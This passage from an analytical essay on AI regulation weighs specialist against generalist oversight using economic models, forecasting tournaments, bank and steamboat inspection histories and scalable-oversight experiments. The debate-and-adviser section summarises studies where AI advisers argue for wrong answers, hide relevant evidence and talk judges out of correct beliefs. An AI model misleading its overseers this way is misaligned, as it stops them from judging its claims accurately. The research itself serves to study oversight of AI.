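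The first reader could catch more serious cases by flagging more reports, but the pile of flagged reports would grow and investigators would trust it less, just as the higher court trusted the extreme judge less. Hiring more investigators would help with the pile but would not recover the five reports that the first reader threw away.

The example assumes that the second reader is more skilled than the first, so it is not evidence that real specialists have this advantage over generalists. The advantage also depends on serious reports resembling something the second reader has learned to recognise. If a new kind of AI failure looks like a harmless bug, both readers may discard the report.

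### Advice from the company

The company that built a frontier model is the best-informed source on many questions about it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of advice from someone with a stake in the answer. In this model, the adviser in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

A simple case shows why. Let *m* be the right amount of freedom for a new AI model, from 0 (keep it in the laboratory) to 1 (release it without restrictions), with every value equally likely. The company knows *m* and the regulator does not. The regulator chooses a level of freedom *y*, and its loss is (*y* − *m*)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The company wants slightly more freedom than is right, so its loss is (*y* − *m* − *b*)², where *b* measures its bias. The company can say anything without penalty, and the regulator cannot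 check it.

If *b* = 0.1 and the regulator believed exact figures, the company would add 0.1 to each of them. The regulator would learn to subtract it, the company would exaggerate further, and the figures would soon be useless. Vaguer advice can still be credible. The company can say "restrict it" when *m* is below 0.3 and "it is fairly safe" when *m* is above 0.3, and the regulator responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. When *m* is 0.3, the company would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. It prefers 0.15 when *m* is lower and 0.65 when *m* is higher, so it gains nothing by lying.

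With this bias, the company cannot credibly send more than two messages. A range of length *L* contributes *L*³/12 to the expected loss, so the regulator's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. The warning narrows *m* to a range of length 0.3 and the reassurance only to one of length 0.7, so a regulator should rely much more on a company's warnings than on its reassurances.

The regulator could instead leave the choice to the company, which would always pick 0.1 too much. The loss would be 0.1², or 0.010, which is lower than the loss from asking for advice, because the company uses everything it knows when it decides but hides much of it when it advises. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the company's advice is uninformative. At *b* = 0.3, the regulator does better to ignore the company and always choose 0.5, with a loss of 0.083, than to let the company decide, with a loss of 0.090.

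| How the regulator decides | Expected loss at *b* = 0.1 | Expected loss at *b* = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uninformed | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Asks the company | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Leaves the choice to the company | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Leaves the choice to the company, up to the best fixed ceiling | 0.009 | 0.054 |
| Uses its own rough test | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Has full in-house knowledge | 0 | 0 |

The value of full in-house knowledge equals the loss the regulator would suffer without it. At the smaller bias, that is 0.031 if the regulator would otherwise have asked the company, and 0.010 if it would have let the company decide. At the larger bias, it is 0.083 unless the regulator can set a ceiling. Expertise is therefore most valuable where the company's interests differ most from the public's. An AI company and the public may want much the same thing when a model gives bad medical advice, but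 quite different things when a safety problem would delay a release and a competitor is about to launch.

The regulator's staff can be useful without knowing as much as the company. Suppose they can run one test, which shows only whether *m* is above or below 0.5. The regulator then chooses 0.25 or 0.75, and its expected loss is 0.021 whatever the company's bias. This is less than the loss from relying on a fully informed company's advice at *b* = 0.1. At *b* = 0.3, the test removes three-quarters of the loss from deciding uninformed.

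A fixed ceiling also helps, even when staff have no expertise. At *b* = 0.3 the best ceiling is 0.7, which reduces the loss from 0.090 to 0.054 by preventing the company's most extreme choices. This supports Calabria's proposal to keep bank rules simple, since industry has most influence where regulators need it to explain the issue. However, a ceiling has to apply to something officials can measure. They can measure the computing power used to train a model, but that is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

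In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Dessein showed more generally that letting the better-informed party decide is better than asking for its advice, unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes things worse unless the conflict is extreme. This result assumes an overseer with no knowledge of its own, so it may count less against licensing than it seems to. Many licensing decisions are also yes or no. *Accept or Reject* finds that for such decisions an uninformed overseer gets the same result from asking for advice as from delegating, and that a more biased adviser gets more bad projects approved.

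Several other assumptions fail for frontier AI. An important one is that the company knows *m* exactly, whereas a real developer may understand its model only roughly. If the company can tell only whether *m* is above or below 0.5, then at *b* = 0.1 it will report this truthfully, because a lie would move the regulator much further than the company wants. The regulator's expected loss is then 0.021 if it asks the company and 0.031 if it lets the company choose, because the company's bias is added to its ignorance. The case for letting the company decide therefore depends on the company knowing its model well.

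The loss is also symmetrical, so wrongly restricting a safe AI model counts as much as wrongly releasing a dangerous one. Few people would accept that for a model that could help someone start an epidemic. A heavier loss for wrongful release would make the regulator more cautious and a company's vague reassurance a worse basis for a decision.

Finally, companies often have evidence that someone could check. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts models in which a company can lie freely with models of disclosure, in which it can withhold information but cannot lie. In disclosure models, a regulator can assume the worst about anything the company withholds, so the company has a reason to publish all but its worst results. But the regulator has to know that the evidence exists, and it will not notice a missing test if nobody in government knows which tests a careful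 developer would run.

### Dependence on industry

In the Sobel–Crawford model the company already has its knowledge, but in a real industry someone has to produce it, and whether they do may depend on how the regulator will use it. The political scientist Nolan McCarty takes this up in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In his model a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm holds most of the knowledge about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself.

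He finds that regulation moves closer to what the firm wants as the subject becomes more complex. He also finds that a firm puts less effort into regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. A tougher regulator could therefore know less than a friendlier one. For instance, an AI company might avoid a thorough test for biological dangers if a bad result would let officials stop a profitable release.

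Capture of this kind affects even honest officials, because everything they know about the subject came from the industry. Replacing them would make no difference unless their replacements had another source of knowledge.

McCarty's central assumption is partly false for frontier AI. Outsiders can test a released model without the company's help, and anyone can study a model whose weights are public. Companies also have their own reasons to test, such as reassuring customers, and a law can require particular tests. His model fits unreleased systems much better. It is best read as describing what happens to a regulator that has no independent way to learn, and therefore as an argument for regulators to acquire one.

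That is harder than hiring a few people. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that this kind of knowledge is generally spread across an industry and may even be latent, so no single company could hand it all over. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) accepts the dependence for now. It proposes that developers, who have most of the expertise, work out adequate safety practices while regulators learn from them, ask independent experts for help and build up their own staff. In the Sobel–Crawford example, this would suit a well-informed company with a small bias. Otherwise it would be risky, and a regulator without its own experts may not know whether those conditions hold.

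*Beyond regulatory capture* argues that the fear of capture has limited understanding of expertise in industries such as oil, aviation and nuclear power, where often only the companies have the necessary knowledge. On this view, regulators and industry have to produce some of their knowledge together. That seems right about how regulators learn, but McCarty's problem remains, since a company still has some control over what the regulator learns from their shared work.

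Disclosure may also give overseers less understanding than these models imply. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes that theories of this type assume an overseer would understand the facts once it had access to them. The evaluation gap makes that assumption doubtful for frontier AI.

### Why officials bother to learn

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why any official would do the hard work of becoming an expert when governments rarely reward good performance with money. In their model, a legislature first sets an official's discretion, meaning how far the official may move policy in either direction. The official then decides whether to acquire expertise, which takes effort. The result of a policy depends partly on circumstances that only an official with expertise can see before choosing. After one period, the official may stay or leave.

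In one formal model, officials are either "zealots", who care about the results of policy, or "slackers", who care only about their own material rewards. Zealots value discretion because it lets them use expertise to get the results they prefer, while slackers place no value on it. So only zealots become experts, and only if the legislature gives them discretion. Job security makes them more willing to acquire expertise because they will have longer to use it.

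There are then two kinds of stable outcome. In one, officials learn little and soon leave. In the other, they are experts who stay for a career and tilt policy towards their own views. Gailmard and Patty conclude that, on these assumptions, it is not possible to have a corps of neutral experts, the ideal behind the American civil service. The legislature faces much the same choice as the regulator did with the company, because it can have fewer mistakes only if it accepts a steady bias.

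The model implies that if an office can only advise and nobody listens to its specialists, the people who care most about AI safety have little reason to join or stay. Real influence over ministers might substitute for formal discretion. Many American officials are also losing job protections, and without job security fewer of them would find expertise worth acquiring. Those who do become experts may have strong views about AI risk. They will look harder for dangers than a slacker would, but they may also raise more false alarms.

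The model concerns expertise that is worth more inside government than outside, such as knowledge of an agency's procedures and records. Skill in testing AI models is the opposite, since companies will pay a great deal for it. Gailmard and Patty say their results hold as long as some of the expertise loses its value when an official leaves. Some AI expertise probably does, such as knowledge of secret intelligence about attackers or of how to use an agency's legal powers. But the labour market already rewards people for learning the rest, so the harder problem for government is keeping the people who have learned it. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) find that retaining motivated experts takes quite different pay and promotion rules when their skills are valuable in the private sector. Rules designed for tax officials may therefore suit AI evaluators poorly, whether or not the prospect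 of a company job makes the evaluators lenient.

### Who gets the hardest problems

Even an agency that keeps some experts will have few of them, so it has to decide which problems they see. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, studied this question for organisations in general. He showed that when it is hard to find out who can solve a problem, it makes sense for front-line workers to learn to solve the common and easy problems and pass the rest to specialists, with the rare problems going to the people who know most.

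Specialization can save a great deal of training. Suppose an agency has 20 junior officials and one expert, and that learning to handle routine problems takes a month, while learning to handle rare ones takes five years. Training each person only for their own work would take less than seven years in total, while training all 21 to handle everything would take more than a century. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that early empirical research supports many of the main predictions of such models, though these mostly concern firms, wages and trade.

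Leaving emergencies to generalists reverses this order. Technical staff handle ordinary cases, and when something strange and dangerous happens, the decision moves up to people who know less about the technology. Defenders usually argue that an emergency also requires authority, which Garicano's model leaves out because everyone in it wants the same thing. But somebody still has to work out what the AI is doing, and his argument implies that the most knowledgeable person available should do that.

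His model also assumes that workers know when they cannot solve a problem, and so pass it on. The investigators who handled the General Motors crashes thought they understood air bags, so they had no reason to ask anyone. A small group of experts at the top of an agency will not help detect problems early if the people below them file the important report as routine. At least some specialists need to read reports as they arrive, or check a sample of those that others have dismissed, even though this takes them away from the hardest cases.

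Passing a problem upwards works when someone higher up has already solved one like it. For a new kind of AI failure, there may be no such person. The agency then has to investigate from the beginning, probably with help from the company and outside researchers. Its own experts are useful mainly because they can follow their findings and notice when an explanation does not fit the evidence.

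## Experiments comparing specialists with non-specialists

In Garicano's argument, the most unusual problems go to whoever knows most. That makes sense only if knowing more makes people better at the work. Researchers have tested this experimentally for two abilities regulators need: predicting events and judging claims made by people who know more than they do.

### Foresight

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began this line of research by collecting predictions from experts on politics for about twenty years. On average, the experts barely beat chance and did worse than simple rules that extended existing trends. In later tournaments for the US intelligence agencies, he and his colleagues found a small group of unusually accurate generalists, whom they called superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that superforecasters remained accurate over several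 years of geopolitical questions.

From June to October 2022, Tetlock and the Forecasting Research Institute compared 80 superforecasters with 89 specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

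The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of paid discussion hardly changed either group's views. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since a forecast for 2100 couldn't soon be proved wrong. An agency that has specialists and generalists discuss distant risks shouldn't expect their views to converge either.

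The experts may also have been an unusual sample. Readers commenting on the announcement noted that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. They also noted that 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the 172 questions. Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate overall as superforecasters. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but as individuals they did not beat a rule that extended the current trend.

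Both experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated progress in AI. The four scored outcomes were results on three tests of language models and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Experts had given these outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. For the gold medal alone, experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

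The specialists were therefore less wrong about AI, but perhaps not because they understood it better. Climate experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and this made them more wrong. They predicted that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may just be optimistic about the technology in their field. That bias would be fairly useful in an AI regulator, since it would lead officials to prepare for more capable models, but four questions, all about the speed of AI progress, are weak evidence.

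By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected advanced AI to arrive later than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. Respondents forecast when most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming that this happens by 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

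The panel also forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR measured a new Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so more than four-fifths of the growth that experts expected by December had already happened.

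A generalist could use the methods that worked best in the tournament. Taking the median of many forecasts greatly improved accuracy, and anyone can extend a trend line. But if specialists and proven forecasters both keep underestimating AI, a regulator needs to measure new models often, which requires more than forecasting skill.

### Judging people who know more

An official who reads a company's safety case has to judge claims without the knowledge behind them. AI researchers study a similar problem because they expect people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. Researchers usually compare debate with a setup in which the judge hears only one adviser, whom they assign to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

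Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked human judges questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The AI debaters had the text, and a tool marked which of their quotations were genuine. Judges who saw only the question and two possible answers were right 60 per cent of the time. This rose to 78 per cent with a single AI adviser and to 88 per cent with debate. The researchers expected people who had read the story to get at least 89 per cent, so debate almost made up for not having read it.

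Later experiments used harder conditions and found smaller gains. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 on which the judges already had strong views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technical developments, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

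| Experiment | Subject | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after one adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues | Unread stories | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

Debate helped in all three experiments, but 58 per cent is not much better than chance. Verified quotations probably explain some of the difference. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which it was right, and the judge would have no way to tell. Khan and colleagues also trained their judges and kept only the better ones, so verified quotations were not the only difference between the experiments.

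A single adviser can persuade a judge to abandon a correct answer. In 140 sessions of the COVID-19 experiment, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Only 49 per cent of those judges were still right at the end. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier experiment many judges went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. When Khan and colleagues made single advisers more persuasive, AI judges became less accurate, whereas more persuasive debaters made them more accurate.

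*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Goodman and Shah, 2024) describes experiments in which AI advisers chose which answer to defend, which is arguably closer to how companies behave than arguing for a side picked at random. Wrong answers still convinced AI judges less often in debate than with one adviser. But when the judges could already see all the material, debate did not reliably beat letting them answer alone.

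*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic stops being useful. One AI model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second criticised it, and a weaker third model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked what it said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to take its criticism on trust and checked less. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the first criticism.

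All the judges in that study were AI models, and five combinations is a small sample. Still, if officials behave similarly, a government could get most of the benefit from one independent review of a company's claims, without a long hearing. The reviewer would have to be better than the officials at finding faults, and the officials would need some technical skill themselves to check the reviewer's objections.

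Debate may also be the wrong format for the least able judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judges did about 6 per cent better when two advisers worked through their disagreement together than when the advisers debated, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

Governments often leave such decisions to committees. Carro and colleagues had small groups of people discuss a debate after reading it, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63 to 62 per cent. Combining separate votes worked better, with groups going from 43 per cent correct before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. Officials might therefore benefit from writing down their own verdicts before they meet.

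### AI assistance in place of technical staff

A government short of specialists could give its generalists an AI model to explain technical material. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of help on 192 people. The questions were outside their knowledge, and GPT-4 answered them correctly 75 per cent of the time. Everyone could talk to the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people checked the model's answers by searching online and became more confident even in the false ones.

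An earlier experiment was more hopeful, in that people working with a model did better than either the model alone or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants answered what they knew and accepted the model's answers to everything else. People may also have talked longer about harder questions, but either way the experiment is poor evidence that laypeople can cross-examine a model successfully.

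A review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both when the person was better than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This suggests that AI assistance helps specialists more than it helps the generalists who might hope to replace them.

Those experiments used old models. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 85 per cent of the science questions that Carro's human judges found so hard, and Gemini 3 Flash 93 per cent, before either was shown any debate. A generalist with such a model would do much better by accepting its answers than by guessing. Forecasting has been harder for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May 2026 AI systems were approaching the combined forecast of users of the website Metaculus but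 remained well behind its professional forecasters.

A model can answer questions about published science because it has learned from the publications, but it has not learned from the internal tests a company ran last week. An official would have to give it the company's records, and would need to know which ones to ask for. If the model came from the company under investigation, the official would need another way to check its answers.

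None of these experiments gave the same technical safety file to specialists and to generalists with AI assistance, so it is still unknown whether the assistance closes the gap between them. Models are also improving fast enough that a result from 2025 might no longer hold.

### Talking about the work and doing it

Collins and Evans distinguish interactional expertise, the ability to converse credibly with specialists, from contributory expertise, the ability to do the specialists' work. An assisted generalist might gain interactional expertise without being able to do the work.

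Harry Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, but could not do their research. He and a physicist each answered seven questions about the field in writing, and nine researchers tried to tell from the answers which of the two was the physicist. Seven of the researchers could not decide, and the other two chose Collins.

A person who can pass as a physicist in conversation can probably also ask a company good questions and notice an evasive answer, which is encouraging for generalists. But Collins needed decades of contact with physicists, and Fulton found that British administrators changed jobs every two or three years. An AI assistant might teach the vocabulary faster, but it's less clear that it would teach which results engineers privately distrust. People usually learn that by spending time with the engineers.

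For simple systems, very little expertise may be enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites a study which found that COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, was only slightly more accurate than untrained volunteers. Anyone with statistical training could assess the program's method if the company disclosed it. A frontier model is harder to inspect, and testing whether its safeguards fail under attack requires someone with contributory expertise, in the agency or at an outside evaluator, to attack them.

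The debate experiments and Collins's test both measured how people judge written answers to a question somebody else had asked. An inspector at an AI company may have to notice a problem before anyone has asked about it, for example from an odd line in a log. The experiments barely tested this ability to detect problems.

The debaters also had equal access to the evidence. A company with an unreleased model decides which tests to run and keeps the results, so an official who hears only from the company is like a judge with one adviser. Two of the three experiments found that a single adviser did not help the judge, and the model of interested advice gives a reason to expect problems when the adviser has a stake in the decision. An outside evaluator with the same access as the company would bring the official's situation closer to a debate.

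Accuracy in a quiz also overstates how well someone would do with real reports, because half the quiz answers are wrong, while serious faults are rare in real reports. If an official judged both serious and harmless reports with the 88 per cent accuracy of Khan's judges, they would catch about nine of the ten serious ones among the thousand reports imagined earlier, but would also flag roughly 119 harmless ones for investigation.

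The judges in these experiments were mostly people recruited online. Senior officials may be better at questioning experts, although Khan and colleagues found that judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript. None of the three experiments had trained specialists judge the same arguments without access to the underlying evidence, so they show how well a layperson can do with help but not how much better a specialist would do.

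## Statistical studies of inspectors, examiners and agency heads

An experiment can change one thing about an official and keep the rest the same, but in real agencies several things usually change at once. When experienced staff leave, an agency has fewer people, and those who remain may know less about the technology, have less practice at the job and have spent less time in their posts. A government that wants to oversee frontier AI needs to know which of these losses weakens oversight, because some can be repaired much faster than others. For example, it could hire twenty machine-learning graduates this year, but not twenty people who have supervised an AI company for a decade.

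### A supervisor that lost its staff

The study closest to an experiment concerns American savings banks, or "thrifts", which mostly made home loans. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied a regional supervisory office that moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas in September 1983. Texas had sought the office since the 1950s and got it once Arkansas lost influence in Congress, so the move was unrelated to the condition of the local thrifts.

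Employees had a few months' notice and poor relocation packages, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Most of the others were clerical staff or junior assistants. Only two field agents remained, and they split nearly 500 thrifts in five states. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally handled no more than three.

The staff who left were mostly supervisors, not examiners. Examiners worked for a federal board in Washington. They checked financial statements for technical breaches and had no authority to question what a thrift's loans were worth. Supervisors visited thrifts, assessed their loans and managers, and pressed the thrifts' boards to correct problems. The district therefore lost most of its ability to judge problems and act on them, and a smaller part of its ability to detect them.

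An earlier version of the study, Kandrac and Schlusche's *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018), reports that examinations in the district fell by 28 per cent. Many of the later examinations lasted part of a day instead of several days, and the share of trainees among examiners was about twice the national figure. A government-wide order to cut staff at the end of 1983 discouraged recruitment, and oversight took about two years to return to normal.

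Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with those in the rest of the country, which followed the same rules. They looked at risky property investments, such as loans to developers, which Congress had recently allowed thrifts to make on a large scale. The share of assets in these investments moved in parallel in the two groups until the supervisors left. It then rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere, and the gap exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. The district's thrifts also grew 15 to 21 per cent more.

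Without accounting devices such as goodwill and deferred losses, the thrifts' capital fell by about 1 per cent of assets relative to that of other thrifts. These devices made their reported capital ratios improve slightly relative to the others, so an official who read only the thrifts' own reports might have thought they were becoming safer.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk caused about 24 more failures and cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. They extrapolated this rough estimate from the effect of similar risks on thrifts elsewhere. The evidence that officials were slow to act is more direct. Among failed thrifts, the odds of having been below the minimum capital requirement a year before failing were about three times as high in the district as elsewhere.

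There is strong evidence that the loss of oversight, rather than the oil industry in Texas and Louisiana, caused the risk-taking. Thrifts in Arkansas also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, though neither state depended much on oil, and leaving out Texas hardly changed the results. Similar commercial banks in the district, whose supervisor was different, showed no such increase in risk.

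It is less clear which part of the loss mattered most. The two remaining agents presumably knew as much as before, but they couldn't supervise 500 institutions, so headcount clearly mattered. The rescue is better evidence about expertise. At the start of 1986 the other districts agreed to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks, and the increase in risk stopped when they arrived. They knew how to supervise thrifts but had no experience of these ones, so skill seems to transfer between firms fairly well. But there was no comparison with untrained staff, and the presence of so many officials may have deterred some of the risk-taking.

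### More hours of supervision

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) studies increases in supervisory attention rather than a collapse. Supervisors normally spend more time on large and risky banks, so a simple comparison would make supervision look harmful. To avoid this problem, the paper uses the Federal Reserve's twelve regional districts. The largest banks in each district get extra attention, even after allowing for their size and complexity. A bank near the top of its district might therefore get more hours of supervision than a very similar bank that ranks much lower in another district.

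The proportion of bad loans at the top-ranked banks was 15 to 25 per cent lower than at their matches. A 20 per cent increase in supervisors' hours was associated with a 9 to 10 per cent fall in the volatility of earnings. The banks did not grow significantly more slowly or earn significantly less. This suggests that close supervision need not hold an industry back, although AI companies compete on speed much more than banks do.

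Hirtle and colleagues measured the hours supervisors worked but could not observe how good the supervisors were. Their result supports more supervision by trained staff, but it doesn't show how much the training contributed. They also suggest that supervisors spread good practice because they see inside many banks, and that supervisors' questions strengthen a bank's own risk managers against colleagues who want quick profits. Both effects would be valuable at AI companies but probably require officials whom the company's technical staff respect.

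Both teams worked for the Federal Reserve, which has an interest in finding that supervision works, although Kandrac and Schlusche studied a different supervisor. More hours also achieve little if officials don't act on what they find, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023.

In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) came closer to separating the effect of the type of supervisor from that of the amount of supervision. State and federal supervisors took turns examining the same American banks under the same rules, and the federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. According to Kandrac and Schlusche, the study found no relationship between the number of examiners and how lenient they were. Two offices can therefore judge the same firm differently for reasons other than staff numbers. Those reasons needn't be technical knowledge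 either, since Agarwal and colleagues found that state and federal supervisors gave different weight to the local economy.

### Steamboat inspectors

Nineteenth-century steamboats offer a comparison between two kinds of inspector. The boats' boilers sometimes exploded, and in 1838 Congress responded with the first federal safety regulation. According to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), it worked badly. Local federal judges appointed the inspectors, whose only pay for the work was $5 per inspection from the boat's owner. The Act did not specify what an inspection should involve, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Even a conscientious inspector could learn little by looking at a boiler without testing it under pressure.

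In 1852 Congress created a federal inspection service and moved the cost of inspections from vessel owners to the government. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots, and they could order changes at any time and question witnesses under oath after an accident, according to The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018).

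Langlois and colleagues give yearly death rates from boiler explosions on the western rivers. The figures below are averages of those rates for the eight years before and the eight years after each Act.

| Period | Deaths per billion person-miles |
| --- | --- |
| 1831–38, before the first Act took effect | 208 |
| 1839–46, after it | 74 |
| 1845–52, before the second Act took effect | 96 |
| 1853–60, after it | 28 |

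Deaths fell by about 70 per cent after the strong Act, but also by almost two-thirds after the weak one. Steamboats had been getting safer since the 1820s, with or without inspectors. Congress also passed the first Act just after an explosion on the *Moselle* killed 151 people, and deaths often fall after an unusually bad year whether or not a new law has any effect.

Langlois and colleagues found no detectable effect from the 1838 Act but a large one from the 1852 Act, after allowing for the long-term trend, the age of the boats and how crowded they were. In 1853 the explosion rate was less than a quarter of what the earlier trend predicted. By 1860 it was a little over half the predicted rate, so the Act may partly have brought forward improvements that would have come anyway.

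At about the same time, boats were also adopting better water gauges, and new pumps kept their boilers full at the dock, where most explosions happened. In the 1830s the government had paid for experiments that disproved several popular theories about why boilers burst, but only 500 copies of the report were printed. A second report in 1849 summarised the findings and had a print run of 10,000. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have done more for safety than the regulations did.

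The Waterways Journal credits the second Act with a larger effect. It reports that deaths on steamboats fell from one in 55,174 people carried to one in 1.7 million after 30 years, but better engineering must account for some of the decline.

The 1852 Act also changed the inspectors' pay, their powers, the test they used and the training of the engineers on board, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the inspectors' own skill. Langlois and colleagues give particular credit to the pressure test. A moderately skilled inspector can do a lot of good with this test, because a weak boiler leaks or bursts during it. Frontier AI has no equivalent test yet, so its inspectors have to rely more on their own judgement. Government-funded research on evaluations might therefore help as much as extra inspectors.

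### Career managers and political appointees

*Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) compared American federal programmes run by career civil servants with those run by political appointees. It used scores from 0 to 100 that the White House budget office had given 614 programmes under President George W. Bush. Half of each score depended on results, and the rest on the programme's purpose, planning and management.

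Programmes under career managers averaged about 70, and those under Senate-confirmed appointees averaged about 64. After allowing for differences in the programmes, Lewis found that appointees' programmes scored 5 to 6 points lower, a modest gap that is roughly the distance between the 90th and 95th percentiles. Bias in the scoring is unlikely to explain the result, because the administration would probably have favoured its own appointees. Appointees may have received harder programmes, but Lewis ran statistical checks and found no sign that this distorted the estimates.

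He then examined which qualities of the managers were associated with better scores. Scores were 4 to 6 points higher when the manager had worked in the same bureau before, and 2 to 2.5 points higher for each additional ten months in charge, up to a limit. About 71 per cent of career managers had worked in the bureau before, compared with 25 per cent of Senate-confirmed appointees, and they had been in charge for an average of 38 months, compared with 20. Both associations with scores weakened when Lewis compared managers only within the same department.

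A master's degree or doctorate made no clear difference, and neither did experience managing a business or working in another federal department. This weakens Macaulay's belief that general ability transfers to any post, and supports Fulton's complaint about rotation. But Lewis admits that generalists might have been sent to the most difficult programmes, or moved around because they had already failed elsewhere.

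His study is weaker evidence for technical specialists than it appears. An accountant with ten years in a nuclear agency would count as experienced, but a newly arrived physicist would not. The study therefore shows the value of knowing an organisation and staying in it, but little about the value of knowing the technology. The scores also measured how well managers ran a programme, not whether anyone had caught a danger early, and only about 7 per cent of the programmes were regulatory.

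Appointees' one advantage was in clarity of purpose and design, where managers who had worked in Congress or the White House scored 13 to 15 points higher. Someone who understands politicians may also be better at persuading them to act on a warning.

Gallo and Lewis (2010), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, studied 1,016 programmes and found lower performance scores under appointees from the president's campaign or party than under other managers. Lewis (2024), in *The Number of Political Appointees*, reviews later research that found agencies with more appointees answered requests for information more slowly and paid more for contracts. Vacancies cause some of these problems, because important posts that need Senate approval are empty 20 to 25 per cent of the time and agencies without a permanent head tend to plan less for the long term.

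### Mixing the two

The most common compromise is a generalist head with specialist staff. *Political Appointments, Civil Service Systems, and Bureaucratic Competence* (Krause, Lewis and Douglas, 2006) provides the best-known statistical support for a similar arrangement. It examines tax revenue forecasts by budget offices in the 50 American states from 1987 to 2002. Forecasts are useful for studying competence because they can later be checked against actual revenue.

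The governor chose the budget director in some states, and a department head did in others. Some states hired the director's staff on merit, under civil service rules, while others let the director hire and dismiss them at will. Krause and colleagues' main model implies these average errors, as a percentage of actual revenue.

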